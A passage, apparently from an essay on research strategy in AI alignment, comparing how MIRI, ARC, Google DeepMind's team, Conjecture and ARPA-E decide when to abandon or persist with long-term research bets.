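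ARPA-E's staff also oversaw many projects, unlike most of the alignment teams, so they could end one without ending their own program. MIRI's leaders had no replacement ready when they gave up the 2017 directions. A large funder could apply ARPA-E's approach to a collection of alignment bets more easily than a small institute could apply it to its only bet.

Google DeepMind's team says that researchers can treat its two-week limit as a time to check in, and can continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress, as long as they choose to do so deliberately. The team also accepts a series of two-week attempts on the same hard problem, each using a different approach. ARC has worked in a similar way for years, discarding methods while keeping its aim. The main difference is that Google DeepMind's team expects each project to produce something it can test on a current model.

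### The case for persistence

A rule that stops bad research early will also stop some good research. Suppose a team drops any bet that fails its first three tests. If sound bets pass half their tests, the team will wrongly drop about 13% of them. If they pass only one test in ten, it will drop about 73%. A rule that works well for comparing classifiers could therefore eliminate most worthwhile theoretical research.

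Theoretical bets often last for years. Logical induction, for example, came more than 60 years after I. J. Good recognized the problem it addresses. Christiano notes that calculations and simulations often surprise mathematicians and physicists, but that they have eventually understood almost every such result well enough to predict it. He takes this as a reason to expect that neural networks also have explanations, though he is less sure that people can find them with reasonable effort.

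Examples like these can make persistence look better than it is, because people remember the problems that researchers eventually solved more easily than the ones that wasted whole careers. Google DeepMind's team says the difficulty is recognizing which ideas are great, not persevering with them. It thinks researchers more often stay too long with an unproductive idea than leave too early. That is an impression from experience, and nobody has counted the abandoned ideas that would have worked.

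A team's past mistakes could also influence how it treats its next bet, whatever the evidence for that bet. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran two experiments with managers of new products and found that persisting with a failing project and abandoning a promising one have distinct effects on how managers escalate their commitment to the next project. Conjecture spent eight months on its first program and three years on its second, but nothing it published shows whether the first experience made it more patient.

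Stopping also does more harm when nobody else continues the work. The commenter who had cited Newton and Darwin to Google DeepMind's team worried that younger researchers were giving up on fundamental progress without knowing what it would be like to achieve it. Older researchers at MIRI and elsewhere had at least known what they were giving up. Agent foundations has preserved some of that knowledge, because several of its researchers moved to Resolution together and its main results are public. The 2017 directions are much harder to revive, since anyone trying would first have to get the unpublished work from MIRI.
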